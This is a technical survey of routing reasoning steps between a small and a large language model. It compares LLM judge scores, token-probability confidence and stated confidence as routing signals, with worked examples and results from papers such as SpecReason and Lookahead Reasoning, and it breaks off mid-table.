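# LLM judges and token probabilities as signals for when a reasoning step needs a stronger model

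## Routing single reasoning steps between a small and a large model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes computation roughly in proportion to the model's size. Given a hard question, current models first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens. Stepwise routing splits the chain of thought between two models. A small model writes by default, and a stronger, large model takes over for some reasoning steps. A reasoning step is usually the text between two blank lines. Escalating a step means having the large model write it.

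To decide whether to pass a step to the large model, the system needs a number for each step, called the routing signal. Two possible signals require no additional trained model. A judge score is a rating that the large model writes when prompted to assess the small model's step. Step confidence is computed from the probabilities that the small model gave its own tokens as it wrote the step.

### Cascades and speculative decoding

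A cascade tries a cheap model first and calls an expensive one only if the cheap model's answer looks poor. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) credits *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) with bringing the idea to commercial language models. *FrugalGPT* routed whole questions. In its case study on financial headlines, a 6-billion-parameter model answered first, a small trained scorer rated the answer, and the system accepted it if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise the question went to a second cheap model with its own threshold, and GPT-4 answered only if that threshold was also missed. The cascade cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate.

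Speculative decoding works on single tokens. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced a version in which a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model computes its own probabilities for all of them in parallel. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the system keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, so the finished text has exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone. If the large model accepts four in five drafted tokens and the small model drafts five at a time, the paper's formulas give 3.69 times the speed for 1.63 times the arithmetic, ignoring the small model's own time and arithmetic.

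A test for exactness will probably reject a draft that begins "Hence" where the large model would almost always write "So", even though the mathematics is the same. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) dropped the exactness requirement in *SpecReason*, a system that routes by judge score, because they held that a reasoning step is useful for its content and hardly at all for its wording. The natural unit is then the step, which is bigger than a token and much smaller than a question.

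### Why one step can matter more than the rest

The steps in a single solution vary in difficulty. In Pan and colleagues' description, a few steps analyse the problem or plan the approach, and most of the others carry out the plan by routine calculation. A small model can often write those routine steps even if it could never solve the whole problem.

In an invented problem, Ana is 4 years younger than Ben, and three times Ana's age is 5 more than twice Ben's. How old is Ben?

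| Step | Small model alone | Large model writes step 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let Ben be x. Then 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 | Let Ben be x. Then 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 |
| 2 | Expand: 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 | Expand: 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 |
| 3 | Subtract 2x: x − 4 = 5 | Subtract 2x: x − 12 = 5 |
| 4 | Ben is 9 | Ben is 17 |

The small model sets the problem up correctly but does not multiply the 4 in step 2. Its steps 3 and 4 follow logically from the resulting false equation, so the final answer is wrong. If step 2 is corrected, the same small model reaches the correct answer. The two models can share a solution without special machinery because each continues from the question and all the steps so far, whichever model wrote them.

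A small model often needs only a few steps rewritten to solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. In *TRIM*, Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues (2026) paired a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and returned control to the small model after every rewritten step. They tested three thresholds for calling the large model on AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. An appendix reports that, at the threshold that called it least, the system solved 28 problems that the small model alone did not, and none needed more than three rewrites. At the threshold that called it most, the system solved 66 such problems, 53 of them with three or fewer rewrites. The appendix also tests letting the large model finish the solution once called. To close half the accuracy gap between the two models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, that variant used about 25% of the tokens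 the large model would write alone, compared with about 9% when control returned after one step.

A wrong step does not always lead to a wrong answer, though. Pan and colleagues point out that models trained for long reasoning often correct their own earlier mistakes, typically after a word such as "Wait". Sending such a step to the large model may be unnecessary, since the small model might have corrected it later.

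### Logits, probabilities and the cost of reading

Before it writes a token, a model computes a logit, a raw number, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the largest logit and the top probability are different measurements. Entropy, H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), measures how spread out the probability is across the tokens. It is 0.44 in this example, 1.10 if the three tokens are equally likely, and 0 if one token has probability 1. Any such statistic at one token is a token confidence, though for entropy a high value means low confidence. Combining token confidences over a step, often by averaging, gives the step confidence.

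None of these numbers measures whether a reasoning step is correct. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that high entropy can accompany useful exploration or confusion, and low entropy can accompany a sound conclusion or an early commitment to a wrong path.

Assessing a step costs less than writing it because a model reads given tokens in parallel (prefill) but writes new ones in sequence (decoding), since each new token depends on those before it. A large model can therefore read a drafted step of 100 tokens in one pass, but would need 100 passes to write it. For large models, *TRIM* puts the cost of prefill at about 10 to 15% of the cost of decoding per token.

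### Rewriting this step or reassigning the next

Routing systems also differ in when they act on the signal. In some, such as SpecReason, the small model drafts a step, the system assesses the draft, and the large model rewrites the step if the draft fails. The rejected text never enters the solution, but the system has to generate the step twice.

Other methods keep the current step and use it to choose which model writes the next one. STEER, introduced in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), bases this choice on step confidence. It discards a draft only at the first step, which the large model rewrites if confidence is low. Keeping later drafts avoids wasted work but risks leaving mistakes in place. In the problem about Ben's age, low confidence at step 2 would bring in the large model only at step 3, after the incorrect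 equation 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 has been written. Unless the large model goes back and corrects the equation, it will still reach the wrong answer, that Ben is 9.

In *GlimpRouter*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the small model generate only the first token of each step. If the entropy at that token is high, the large model generates the whole step. This avoids both discarding a draft and bringing in the large model late. They found that as this entropy rose, the two models' continuations became less similar in wording and meaning. Similarity is only indirect evidence of whether a step needs the large model, since both models can agree on a wrong step, but it does help indicate whether switching models would change anything.

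### Who assesses, and how the assessment is read

The system reads a judge score from the large model's written output and a step confidence from the small model's token probabilities. Pairing either model with either type of output gives four kinds of signal.

| | Read from written words | Read from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model assesses** | Its stated confidence, or its written check of its own work | Its step confidence, or its verdict probability |
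| **Large model assesses** | Its judge score | Its probabilities for the drafted tokens, or its verdict probability |

Stated confidence is the certainty a model reports in words or numbers. A verdict probability is the probability a model gives to its own "yes" or "no" when asked whether a step is right. Each of the table's four cells has a working example or a similar method. AutoMix, a router for whole questions that Kapoor and colleagues used as a baseline, prompts the small model to verify its own answer. Speculative decoding uses the large model's probabilities for drafted tokens. The table excludes process reward models (PRMs), models trained to score single reasoning steps, because they add a third assessor.

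The judge score and step confidence differ in both the form of the signal and the model that provides it, so comparing them cannot show why one performs better. If step confidence does better, probabilities may carry more information than a written digit, or it may equally be that the model that wrote a step provides better evidence about it than a model that only read it. Comparing SpecReason with STEER adds another difference, because SpecReason rewrites the current step while STEER reassigns the next one. To isolate the effect of the signal's form, an experimenter would keep the large model as assessor and compare the rating it writes with the probabilities behind that rating. To isolate the effect of the assessor, the experimenter would compare the two models' verdict probabilities on the same steps.

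### Ranking well with the wrong numbers

A routing signal can have good discrimination, good calibration, or both. Discrimination is how well it ranks wrong steps below right ones, and calibration is how closely its values, read as probabilities, match the observed frequency of right steps. Each of the six invented steps below has a signal meant as the probability that the step is right.

| Step | Signal | Right? |
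|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | yes |
| B | 0.98 | yes |
| C | 0.97 | yes |
| D | 0.95 | no |
| E | 0.94 | yes |
| F | 0.91 | no |

The signal is badly calibrated, averaging 0.96 when only 67% of the steps are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups steps with similar values and averages the gap between each group's mean value and its fraction of right steps. With all six steps in one group, it is 0.29. The signal still ranks the steps well. In seven of the eight possible pairs of a right step and a wrong one, the right step has the higher value. That fraction, 0.875, is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. For comparison, *TRIM* reports that the lowest PRM score in a solution separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.94 on MATH-500 and 0.84 on AIME.

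Routing by a threshold requires only a ranking of the steps. Escalating every step below 0.96 sends both wrong steps to the large model, along with step E, which didn't need it. Subtracting 0.5 from every value and from the threshold would send the same three steps. A signal of 0.67 for every step would be perfectly calibrated on these six but useless for choosing which ones to escalate.

These values can't be taken at face value when setting the threshold, because escalating only below 0.5 would never call the large model. Lee and colleagues searched a grid of thresholds for STEER and for every baseline and kept the best. A threshold chosen this way can work poorly on new material if the scores shift.

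### The chance of error and the gain from escalating

Even a perfect estimate of the chance that a step is wrong would not be the ideal signal, because the large model can fail too. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved what the best rule is for a cascade of two classifiers. It calls the second model exactly when

P(large model right) − P(small model right) > c,

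where c is the cost of the call in units of accuracy. Suppose c is 0.1. On one step the small model has a 30% chance of being right and the large model 35%. On another the figures are 60% and 95%. A signal that tracks error alone escalates the first step before the second. The optimal rule leaves the first alone, where the call would buy 5 points for the price of 10, and escalates the second.

The small model's confidence is sometimes enough to decide which cases need the large model. The same paper shows that routing by confidence matches the optimal rule whenever it puts cases in the same order as the difference between the two models' chances of being correct, for instance when the large model is equally reliable on every case. It can fail when the large model is strong on only some kinds of case. The proof concerns single classifications. Reasoning steps are more complicated because the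 value of each step depends on how later steps use it.

That dependence can eliminate the gain. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish solutions whose latest step is the first wrong one, which a rewrite may fix, from solutions that went wrong earlier. In the problem about Ben's age, a large model that rewrites step 3 from the false equation may only reproduce x − 4 = 5. One of their routers treats solutions that went wrong earlier as unrecoverable. This is too pessimistic for models that go back and correct themselves, but it keeps the system from using a lot of compute on those solutions.

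Some escalations are wasted because the large model's step is no better than the small model's draft. *Arbitrage* (Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) examined a system that escalates whenever a PRM scores the draft below a threshold. When the system escalated 70% of steps, the large model's version scored no better on the same PRM for about 40% of all steps, or more than half of those escalated. Sometimes the draft was right and the PRM had scored it too low; on the hardest steps, both models could make the same mistake. Escalation can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. On the financial headlines, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model right for about 6% of items.

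In *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning*, Si, Lee and Bastani (2026) train a router to succeed on nearly all the problems that the large model would solve alone, and do not penalise it for failing on problems that the large model also fails.

Neither a judge score nor a step confidence estimates the gain directly. Zeng and colleagues found that the small model's probabilities can show where the two models' continuations are likely to differ, but a different step is not necessarily better. The judge score comes from the large model, but that model is prompted to rate the draft rather than predict its own success. Measuring the gain directly would require the large model to write every step, which would defeat the purpose of routing. Maheswaran and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to use the draft to predict the gain. Its predictions had a rank correlation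 of only about 0.15 with the measured gain, where 1 is perfect agreement, but routing by them still gave higher accuracy than the PRM threshold at nearly every rate of escalation.

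## How a large model scores a small model's steps

Later papers on stepwise routing commonly use SpecReason (Pan et al., NeurIPS 2025) as the baseline for routing by judge score. In SpecReason, the large model gets one short extra prompt after each step the small model drafts.

### Draft, score, then accept or rewrite

The small model writes one step of the solution. The large model reads this draft, followed by a prompt to rate the step's usefulness, and writes a single digit from 0 to 9. If the digit is at or above a fixed threshold, such as 7, the system keeps the draft and the small model writes the next step. Otherwise, the system deletes the draft and the large model writes that step itself. The large model has already processed the earlier steps, so judging takes about as long as writing one or two tokens.

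Pan and colleagues illustrate this with an AIME problem. Aya walks 9 kilometres at s kilometres per hour and spends t minutes in a coffee shop, for a total of 4 hours. If she walks at s + 2 kilometres per hour and spends the same t minutes in the shop, the total is 2 hours and 24 minutes. How many minutes would the walk and coffee stop take at s + ½ kilometres per hour?

| Small model's draft | Score | What enters the solution |
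|---|---|---|
| Announces that it will go through the problem step by step | 6 | Large model's version, which names s and t as the unknowns |
| 240 − t = 9/s and 144 − t = 9/(s + 2) | 2 | Large model's version: 9/s + t/60 = 4 and 9/(s + 2) + t/60 = 2.4 |
| Plans to solve for s and t, then use s + ½ | 8 | The draft |
| Replaces t/60 with a single variable | 8 | The draft |

The second draft mixes units, with minutes on the left of each equation and hours on the right. The small model, working alone, carried that mistake through to an answer of 1,055 minutes. With the two rewrites, the solution reached the right answer, 204.

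The first draft contains no mistakes. It scored 6, presumably because it adds nothing, and with a threshold of 7 that is low enough to bring in the large model. A judge score rates how useful a step is, so it can be low because the step is wrong or because it adds nothing, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. This also means the score is not a probability that the step is correct.

Pan and colleagues describe the threshold as a control on how far a draft may depart from what the large model would have written, and a higher threshold is supposed to allow fewer departures. For example, a draft could write the equation 9/s + t/60 = 4 in different notation, or with a new symbol for t/60, and still be correct, while 9/s + t = 4 would be wrong. But the large model has not written its own version when it scores the draft, so it has nothing to compare the draft with.

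A second control reserves the first n steps for the large model. Planning tends to come at the start, and a good plan helps every later step. Increasing n from 0 to 40 raised accuracy from 33.2% to 37.3% and average time per problem from 270 to 293 seconds. The effect is modest and smaller than that of the threshold.

### Results with a limit of 8,192 tokens

The experiments used two large models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and a preview version of Skywork-OR1. They paired each with two small models with 1.5 billion parameters, one that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model (R1-1.5B) and one from Zyphra. The tests were AIME, MATH (competition problems), and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). Solutions were limited to 8,192 tokens. The ranges below cover all three tests and compare each pair with the large model working alone under the same limit.

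| Large and small model | Times faster | Accuracy gain, points | Steps the small model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, R1-1.5B | 1.5–2.5 | 1.3–3.6 | 38–80% |
| QwQ-32B, Zyphra | 1.6–3.0 | 4.0–9.0 | 37–71% |
| Skywork, R1-1.5B | 1.4–2.5 | 0.4–1.7 | 39–70% |
| Skywork, Zyphra | 1.7–2.4 | 1.4–5.0 | 41–67% |

SpecReason was 1.4 to 3.0 times faster and 0.4 to 9.0 points more accurate. With QwQ-32B as the large model, it gained the most speed on MATH, where the small models perform closest to the large one and more of their drafts pass.

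The choice of judge mattered in these experiments. Skywork follows instructions a little less well than QwQ-32B, and Pan and colleagues had to set a higher threshold for it to avoid losing accuracy. They did the same for a 70-billion-parameter model from the R1 family, which they regard as weaker than QwQ-32B despite its size. With this judge, the small model wrote 23% of the steps on AIME, compared with 41% under QwQ-32B, and the speedup fell from 1.9 times to 1.5 times.

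To show what the threshold does, they varied it for QwQ-32B and R1-1.5B on a random subset of each test.

| Test | Accuracy, threshold 3 | Accuracy, threshold 7 | Seconds, threshold 3 | Seconds, threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.4% | 63.7% | 36 | 69 |
| AIME | 22.3% | 39.3% | 109 | 262 |
| GPQA | 33.1% | 50.7% | 73 | 223 |

On MATH, the looser threshold halves the time and lowers accuracy by about 4 points. On AIME and GPQA, accuracy falls by 17 points or more, because the gap between the small and large models is much wider there and more of the accepted drafts are bad. These results are good evidence that the threshold trades accuracy for time, but weaker evidence that the judge chooses the right steps to hand over, since any rule that gave the large model more steps would also tend to raise both accuracy and latency. Testing the judge's choices requires a comparison with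 random routing at the same rate, which other researchers later ran.

### Why accuracy rose

Surprisingly, a solution written partly by a weak model can beat one written entirely by a strong model. Pan and colleagues attribute this mainly to length. The small models are less wordy, so a solution that adopts many of their steps is shorter. QwQ-32B alone used 1.2 to 2.0 times as many tokens as SpecReason did when pairing QwQ-32B with the Zyphra model.

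Solution length affects scores because of the token limit. Suppose the large model would need 9,000 tokens to reach the right answer. With a limit of 8,192, it is cut off and scores nothing, while a mixed solution that reaches the answer in 6,000 tokens gets full marks, even if its reasoning is no better. Pan and colleagues checked this on AIME by changing the limit for the same pair of models. SpecReason led QwQ-32B by 16.2 points at 4,096 tokens and by 4.7 points at 8,192.

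They also credit the scoring itself, which they think adds a more structured check to the large model's usual review of its own work. That may be true, but they report no experiment that isolates the effect of scoring, and the shrinking lead is what the length explanation predicts. If the large model had enough room to finish, the lead might disappear or become a deficit.

Shorter solutions also account for part of the speedup. A mixed solution with half as many tokens would take about half the time even if the large model wrote all of it. The reported speed gains therefore combine faster steps with fewer tokens, and only the faster steps come directly from routing.

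### Agreement with Math-Shepherd

To test whether the judge, QwQ-32B, can tell good steps from bad, Pan and colleagues compared it with Math-Shepherd, a PRM built on Mistral-7B. Both models scored the steps that R1-1.5B drafted on AIME. The researchers sorted the steps into ten bins by Math-Shepherd's score, from 0 to 1, and averaged QwQ-32B's digit scores within each bin. The averages rose with the PRM's score. They call the correlation strong, particularly for poor steps, to which both models gave low scores.

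An average judge score doesn't show how many steps a router would keep. Four steps with scores of 2, 3, 8 and 9 average 5.5, and so do four steps with scores of 5, 5, 6 and 6. At a threshold of 7, the system keeps two steps from the first group and none from the second. In the published plot, the average judge score rises only from about 4 to about 6 across the PRM's whole range, so even the steps that Math-Shepherd scored highest fall below a threshold of 7 on average. Which drafts pass depends on how individual scores spread around those averages, which the plot does not show.

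Even a perfect correlation with Math-Shepherd's scores would not show that the digit identifies correct steps, because Math-Shepherd makes mistakes too. For example, 30 of 100 drafted steps might be wrong, with 15 garbled and 15 that read smoothly but contain an algebra mistake. If both scorers marked down only the garbled steps, they would agree on every step and miss half the errors. Language models could plausibly share such errors because they learn from similar text. A better test would measure how well the digit separates correct steps from incorrect ones, using steps whose correctness people or a formal checker had established.

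A later experiment suggests that QwQ-32B rejects many sound steps. In *TrigReason*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had it judge R1-1.5B's correct solutions to three AIME problems, and at a threshold of 7 it rejected between 50% and 81% of the steps. It also rejected up to 64% of the steps in solutions it had written itself. A correct solution can include bad steps, so some of the rejections of R1-1.5B's steps may have been justified. QwQ-32B's rejections of its own steps are harder to justify, because replacing a step with another from the same model gains little on average.

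### Reruns with a longer limit

Two groups have since run SpecReason's scoring with limits high enough for the large model to finish. Each group used it as a baseline for its own system, which is a reason for some caution, but their results agree closely.

In *ConfSpec*, Liu and He (2026) paired DeepSeek's R1-1.5B with R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, and allowed 32,000 tokens. They tested the pair on the 2024 AIME problems (AIME24), the easier AMC contest, MATH-500, GPQA and the programming test HumanEval. Speeds are relative to running R1-32B alone.

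| Test | Large model alone | SpecReason, threshold 7 | SpecReason, threshold 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 68.5% | 38.3%, 1.54× | 60.2%, 0.82× |
| AMC | 94.2% | 80.8%, 2.06× | 88.9%, 1.06× |
| MATH-500 | 92.4% | 78.2%, 1.89× | 84.6%, 1.13× |
| GPQA | 61.7% | 51.1%, 1.41× | 58.6%, 0.76× |
| HumanEval | 93.1% | 75.6%, 1.72× | 90.2%, 1.05× |

At threshold 7, SpecReason is fast but loses 30 points on AIME24. At threshold 9, the strictest setting because 9 is the highest digit, it recovers most of the loss, but on AIME24 and GPQA it is both slower and less accurate than the large model alone. A second pair, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, had a lower relative speed than the DeepSeek pair at threshold 7 and a higher one at threshold 9. On AIME24, the Qwen3 pair scored 40.2% at 1.29 times the large model's speed with threshold 7, and 69.4% at 1.08 times its speed with threshold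 9. The large model alone scored 80.2%.

An earlier rerun by Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning*, used the same DeepSeek pair and a similar limit. The pair scored 37.9% at threshold 7 and 58.3% at threshold 9, while the large model alone scored 70.8%. The share of drafts that passed fell from 81% at threshold 7 to 39% at threshold 9. Whole-digit scores allow only one setting between those two, so the operator has little control over how much work each model does. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their scale is coarse and suggest using the probabilities the model assigns to the digits.

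The strongest evidence against the judge in that experiment is a control in which Fu and colleagues accepted 40% of drafts at random and got 59.6% on AIME24. The judge at threshold 9 accepted almost the same share and got 58.3%. Each figure has an uncertainty of more than 5 points, so the judge may have done slightly better or slightly worse than chance, but the results show no benefit from reading the drafts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the judge barely discriminated between drafts. It accepted 93% of them at threshold 9, and accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.9%.

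Liu and He argue that scoring steps for usefulness favours those that are fluent but wrong, and that an accepted error then misleads the model in every later step. This fits the results, though they compared final answers and did not check which wrong steps had been accepted.

The slowdown at threshold 9 comes from the time spent on rejected drafts. If all steps are equally long and the large model takes one unit of time per step, SpecReason takes d + j + (1 − a), where d is the time to draft a step, j is the time to judge it and a is the share of drafts accepted. It therefore saves time only when a is greater than d + j. Fu and colleagues' 39% acceptance and Liu and He's relative speed of 0.82 imply that d + j is about 0.61. That seems high for a 1.5-billion-parameter drafter and a single judging pass, so the solutions probably also grew longer. Liu and He argue that once the judge accepts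 a bad step, the small model cannot recover and its next drafts keep failing.

### What could explain the difference

Pan and colleagues found a small gain over the large model, while the reruns found a large loss. The token limit is the most obvious explanation. In the threshold sweep, SpecReason scored 39.3% on AIME at threshold 7, and on the full tests it beat QwQ-32B by at most 3.6 points with the same small model, so QwQ-32B alone probably scored in the thirties. The large model in Liu and He's test, which had the same number of parameters and four times the token limit, scored 68.5%. When a token limit holds the large model's score down to a level the mixed solution can match, routing appears to lose no accuracy. SpecReason's own scores at threshold 7 were close in the two settings, 39.3% and 38.3%, although this may be partly coincidence because the models and problems differ.

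The judges also differed, and scores from different models are not on the same scale. When Zhao and colleagues had four large models score the same solutions, the models' average scores ranged from 1.87 to 8.93. QwQ-32B seems to be a strict judge. In Pan and colleagues' main AIME results, the small model wrote 41% of the steps, about half the share that R1-32B accepted at threshold 7. A threshold of 7 is thus much looser with R1-32B than with QwQ-32B, so the 38.3% result is not strong evidence against SpecReason. The result at threshold 9 is stronger evidence, because R1-32B accepted about as large a share there as QwQ-32B had, and accuracy was still 8 to 12 points below the large model's.

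Hardware affects only the speeds, but avoiding the large model saves less time when that model runs faster. Pan and colleagues used two A6000 graphics cards, and Liu and He used H200s, which are much faster. When Pan and colleagues moved to better hardware for their 70-billion-parameter test, the large model's time per token fell by a factor of 1.5 relative to QwQ-32B on the old cards, while the small model's fell by a factor of only 1.1.

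Zeng and colleagues tested SpecReason with a stronger drafter, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scores 48.3% on AIME24 by itself, compared with 28.5% for R1-1.5B in Fu and colleagues' test. With this drafter, SpecReason matched the large model's accuracy, at 60.0% with Qwen3-32B and 57.5% with R1-32B, and took 20 to 27% less time. The length limits were probably tighter here too, since Qwen3-32B by itself scored 60.0%, compared with 80.2% in Liu and He's test. Random routing scored 56.7% with either large model and was faster than SpecReason. The judge's advantage over random routing was therefore 3.3 points with Qwen3-32B, equivalent to one of AIME24's 30 problems, and 0.8 points with R1-32B.

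None of the published runs described here changes only one of these factors. Repeating the original experiment with QwQ-32B and a 32,000-token limit would show how much of the difference is due to the limit. Adding random routing at the same acceptance rate would show how much the judge contributes.

*DREAM-R* (2026) tested SpecReason with models that also read images, and its results agree with the reruns. It reports that SpecReason's digit scores tend to cluster together or jump to the extremes, so a small change in threshold can switch many decisions at once. The tests also found low acceptance and reduced accuracy.

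### Comparing the draft with the large model's own step

In Fu and colleagues' own system, Lookahead Reasoning, the large model writes its own version of each step, and a separate judge checks whether it means the same as the small model's. This is an easier task than judging whether a step is good.

The small model drafts several steps in a row, six by default. Meanwhile, the large model writes its own version of each step in parallel, continuing from the small model's earlier drafts. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, then compares each pair in order. It is prompted to check whether the two steps have the same meaning and the same numerical results, and to answer "unaligned" if it cannot decide. The system keeps the drafts before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched draft with the large model's version, and discards all later steps because both models based them on the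 rejected draft.

Suppose the first two of three drafts match and the third does not. If the small model takes time t for a step and the large model T, the solution has grown by three steps in roughly 2t + T, where the large model alone would have needed 3T. More generally, if each draft passes with probability α, the average number accepted before a failure is α/(1 − α). Writing c for t/T, and ignoring the judge's time, the speed gain is

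(1 + α/(1 − α)) / (1 + c·α/(1 − α)),

provided the small model can draft far enough ahead. On AIME24, 47% of drafts passed. With c at 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, the formula gives 1.6. The measured gain on AIME peaked at about 1.4.

Lookahead Reasoning saves time but not computation. The large model writes a version of every step, including some that the system discards, so it does more work than it would alone. The method therefore suits an operator who has idle hardware and wants answers sooner.

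The results show that the judge's question matters a great deal. With the comparison judge, AIME24 accuracy was 69.2%, against 70.8% for the large model alone and 59.6% when steps were accepted at random at a slightly lower rate. A 32-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 7-billion one. Across all the tests and both model families, accuracy ranged from 2.1 points below the large model's to about 1 point above it, at 1.04 to 1.71 times the speed. Adding ordinary speculative decoding inside each step raised the highest speedup to 2.11 times. In a rerun that supports these results, Liu and He measured 67.3% accuracy on AIME24, 1.2 points below the large model, at 1.38 times the speed.

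A comparison judge's errors are also less harmful. If it rejects a correct draft that took a different approach, the system uses the large model's step and loses only time. If both models make the same mistake, the judge accepts the draft, but the solution is no worse than the large model's would have been. The harmful errors are those where the judge wrongly rates two steps as equivalent.

To make matches more likely, Fu and colleagues had the small model draft several alternatives for each step and accepted any that matched. With eight alternatives, 74% of steps on AIME24 passed. But each alternative gave the 7-billion-parameter judge another chance to wrongly find a match, and accuracy fell from 69.2% to 64.6%. With the 32-billion-parameter judge, it fell only from 69.0% to 67.3%. The extra drafting and checking used up the time saved, so the system was no faster than the large model alone.

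## When stated confidence and judge scores are unreliable

SpecReason's digit is one model's rating of another model's step. A router could instead prompt the small model to state how confident it is in its own work, so that the large model would not have to read the step. Both numbers are generated as text, and both can be high when the mathematics is wrong. However, the evidence on them comes from largely separate research. Studies of stated confidence mostly test whole answers to factual or multiple-choice questions, while studies of judges test whether a model can find the mistakes in a solution it is given.

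### Near-maximum confidence, right or wrong

Small models usually report very high confidence when prompted for a percentage. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and prompted them to follow each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of a model's readable replies gave a score of 95 or more, and the lowest rate for any model was 72%. Two models never gave a score below 50. The scores' AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so they ranked right answers above wrong ones only a little better than chance.

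Cacioli also tried a prompt with ten verbal confidence categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five models that had answered 59 to 76% of the questions correctly with the numerical prompt got no more than 4.2% right with this one. The failure may be specific to that prompt, but it shows that asking for confidence can change the answer as well as the rating.

Stated confidence can be least accurate on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. After each answer, the models gave the probability that it was correct in response to a second prompt. They got 16 to 29% of the questions right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their average token probability for the chosen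 option.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence had the higher ECE for every model, but Gemma's token probabilities were badly calibrated too. The ECE of a token probability also depends on how that probability is defined. Karmakar and Chatterjee divided the probability of the chosen option by the total for all valid options, and leaving out that division changed the ECE by 0.149 on average across all their tests. On four easier tasks, the two signals were usually much closer, and sometimes stated confidence was better calibrated. The MMLU-Pro result therefore applies to small models on questions they mostly get wrong, which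 is when a warning is most useful for routing.

Some replies contained no usable number. With one paraphrase of the question prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test, and in fewer than 80% on each of the five datasets. With most of the other wordings, it exceeded 80%. A router therefore needs a default for replies without a readable confidence. With a prompt like this one, escalating every such step could send nearly all the work to the large model, while keeping those steps on the small model would leave the confidence signal with almost no effect on routing.

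### A threshold with nothing to separate

Stated confidence could still be useful for routing even if it were poorly calibrated, since a threshold depends only on how the answers are ranked. Bunching is a harder problem because a threshold can't separate answers with the same score. The table shows two signals for the same eight hypothetical answers.

| Answer | Right? | Spread-out signal | Bunched signal |
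|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 97 | 95 |
| 2 | yes | 91 | 95 |
| 3 | no | 84 | 95 |
| 4 | yes | 78 | 95 |
| 5 | yes | 71 | 95 |
| 6 | no | 52 | 95 |
| 7 | yes | 45 | 95 |
| 8 | no | 30 | 80 |

With the spread-out signal, escalating everything below 60 sends answers 6, 7 and 8 to the large model, and two of those are wrong. The operator can send more or fewer by moving the threshold. With the bunched signal, every threshold from 81 to 95 sends only answer 8, and any higher threshold sends all eight. To escalate three answers, the operator would have to add two of the seven tied answers at random, and would catch 1.6 wrong answers on average.

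The problem barely shows in the AUROC, which is 0.73 for the spread-out signal and 0.67 for the bunched one, because a tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as half a success. Cacioli makes the same point about the seven small models, whose AUROC values depend mostly on the few replies below the ceiling. Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't help, because equal scores stay equal.

Larger models do somewhat better. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports confidence ratings on a four-point scale from 20 models. The 14 that passed a basic check for usable variation had an average AUROC of 0.62. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the best, reached 0.72, and keeping only the 80% of answers it rated most confident raised accuracy from 92.7% to 96.6%. That gain is useful, but a routing system would normally use a model like this as its large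 model.

### Results in favour of stated confidence

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling their answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) cites this result but adds that stated confidence remains too high under simple prompts.

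Models trained to reason at length seem to state their confidence more accurately. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked through a question, reasoned about how sure it was, and then chose one of ten ranges from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning model was better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count may be slightly off, because the published tables list identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on all six datasets, which looks like a copying error.

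| Test | Measure | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
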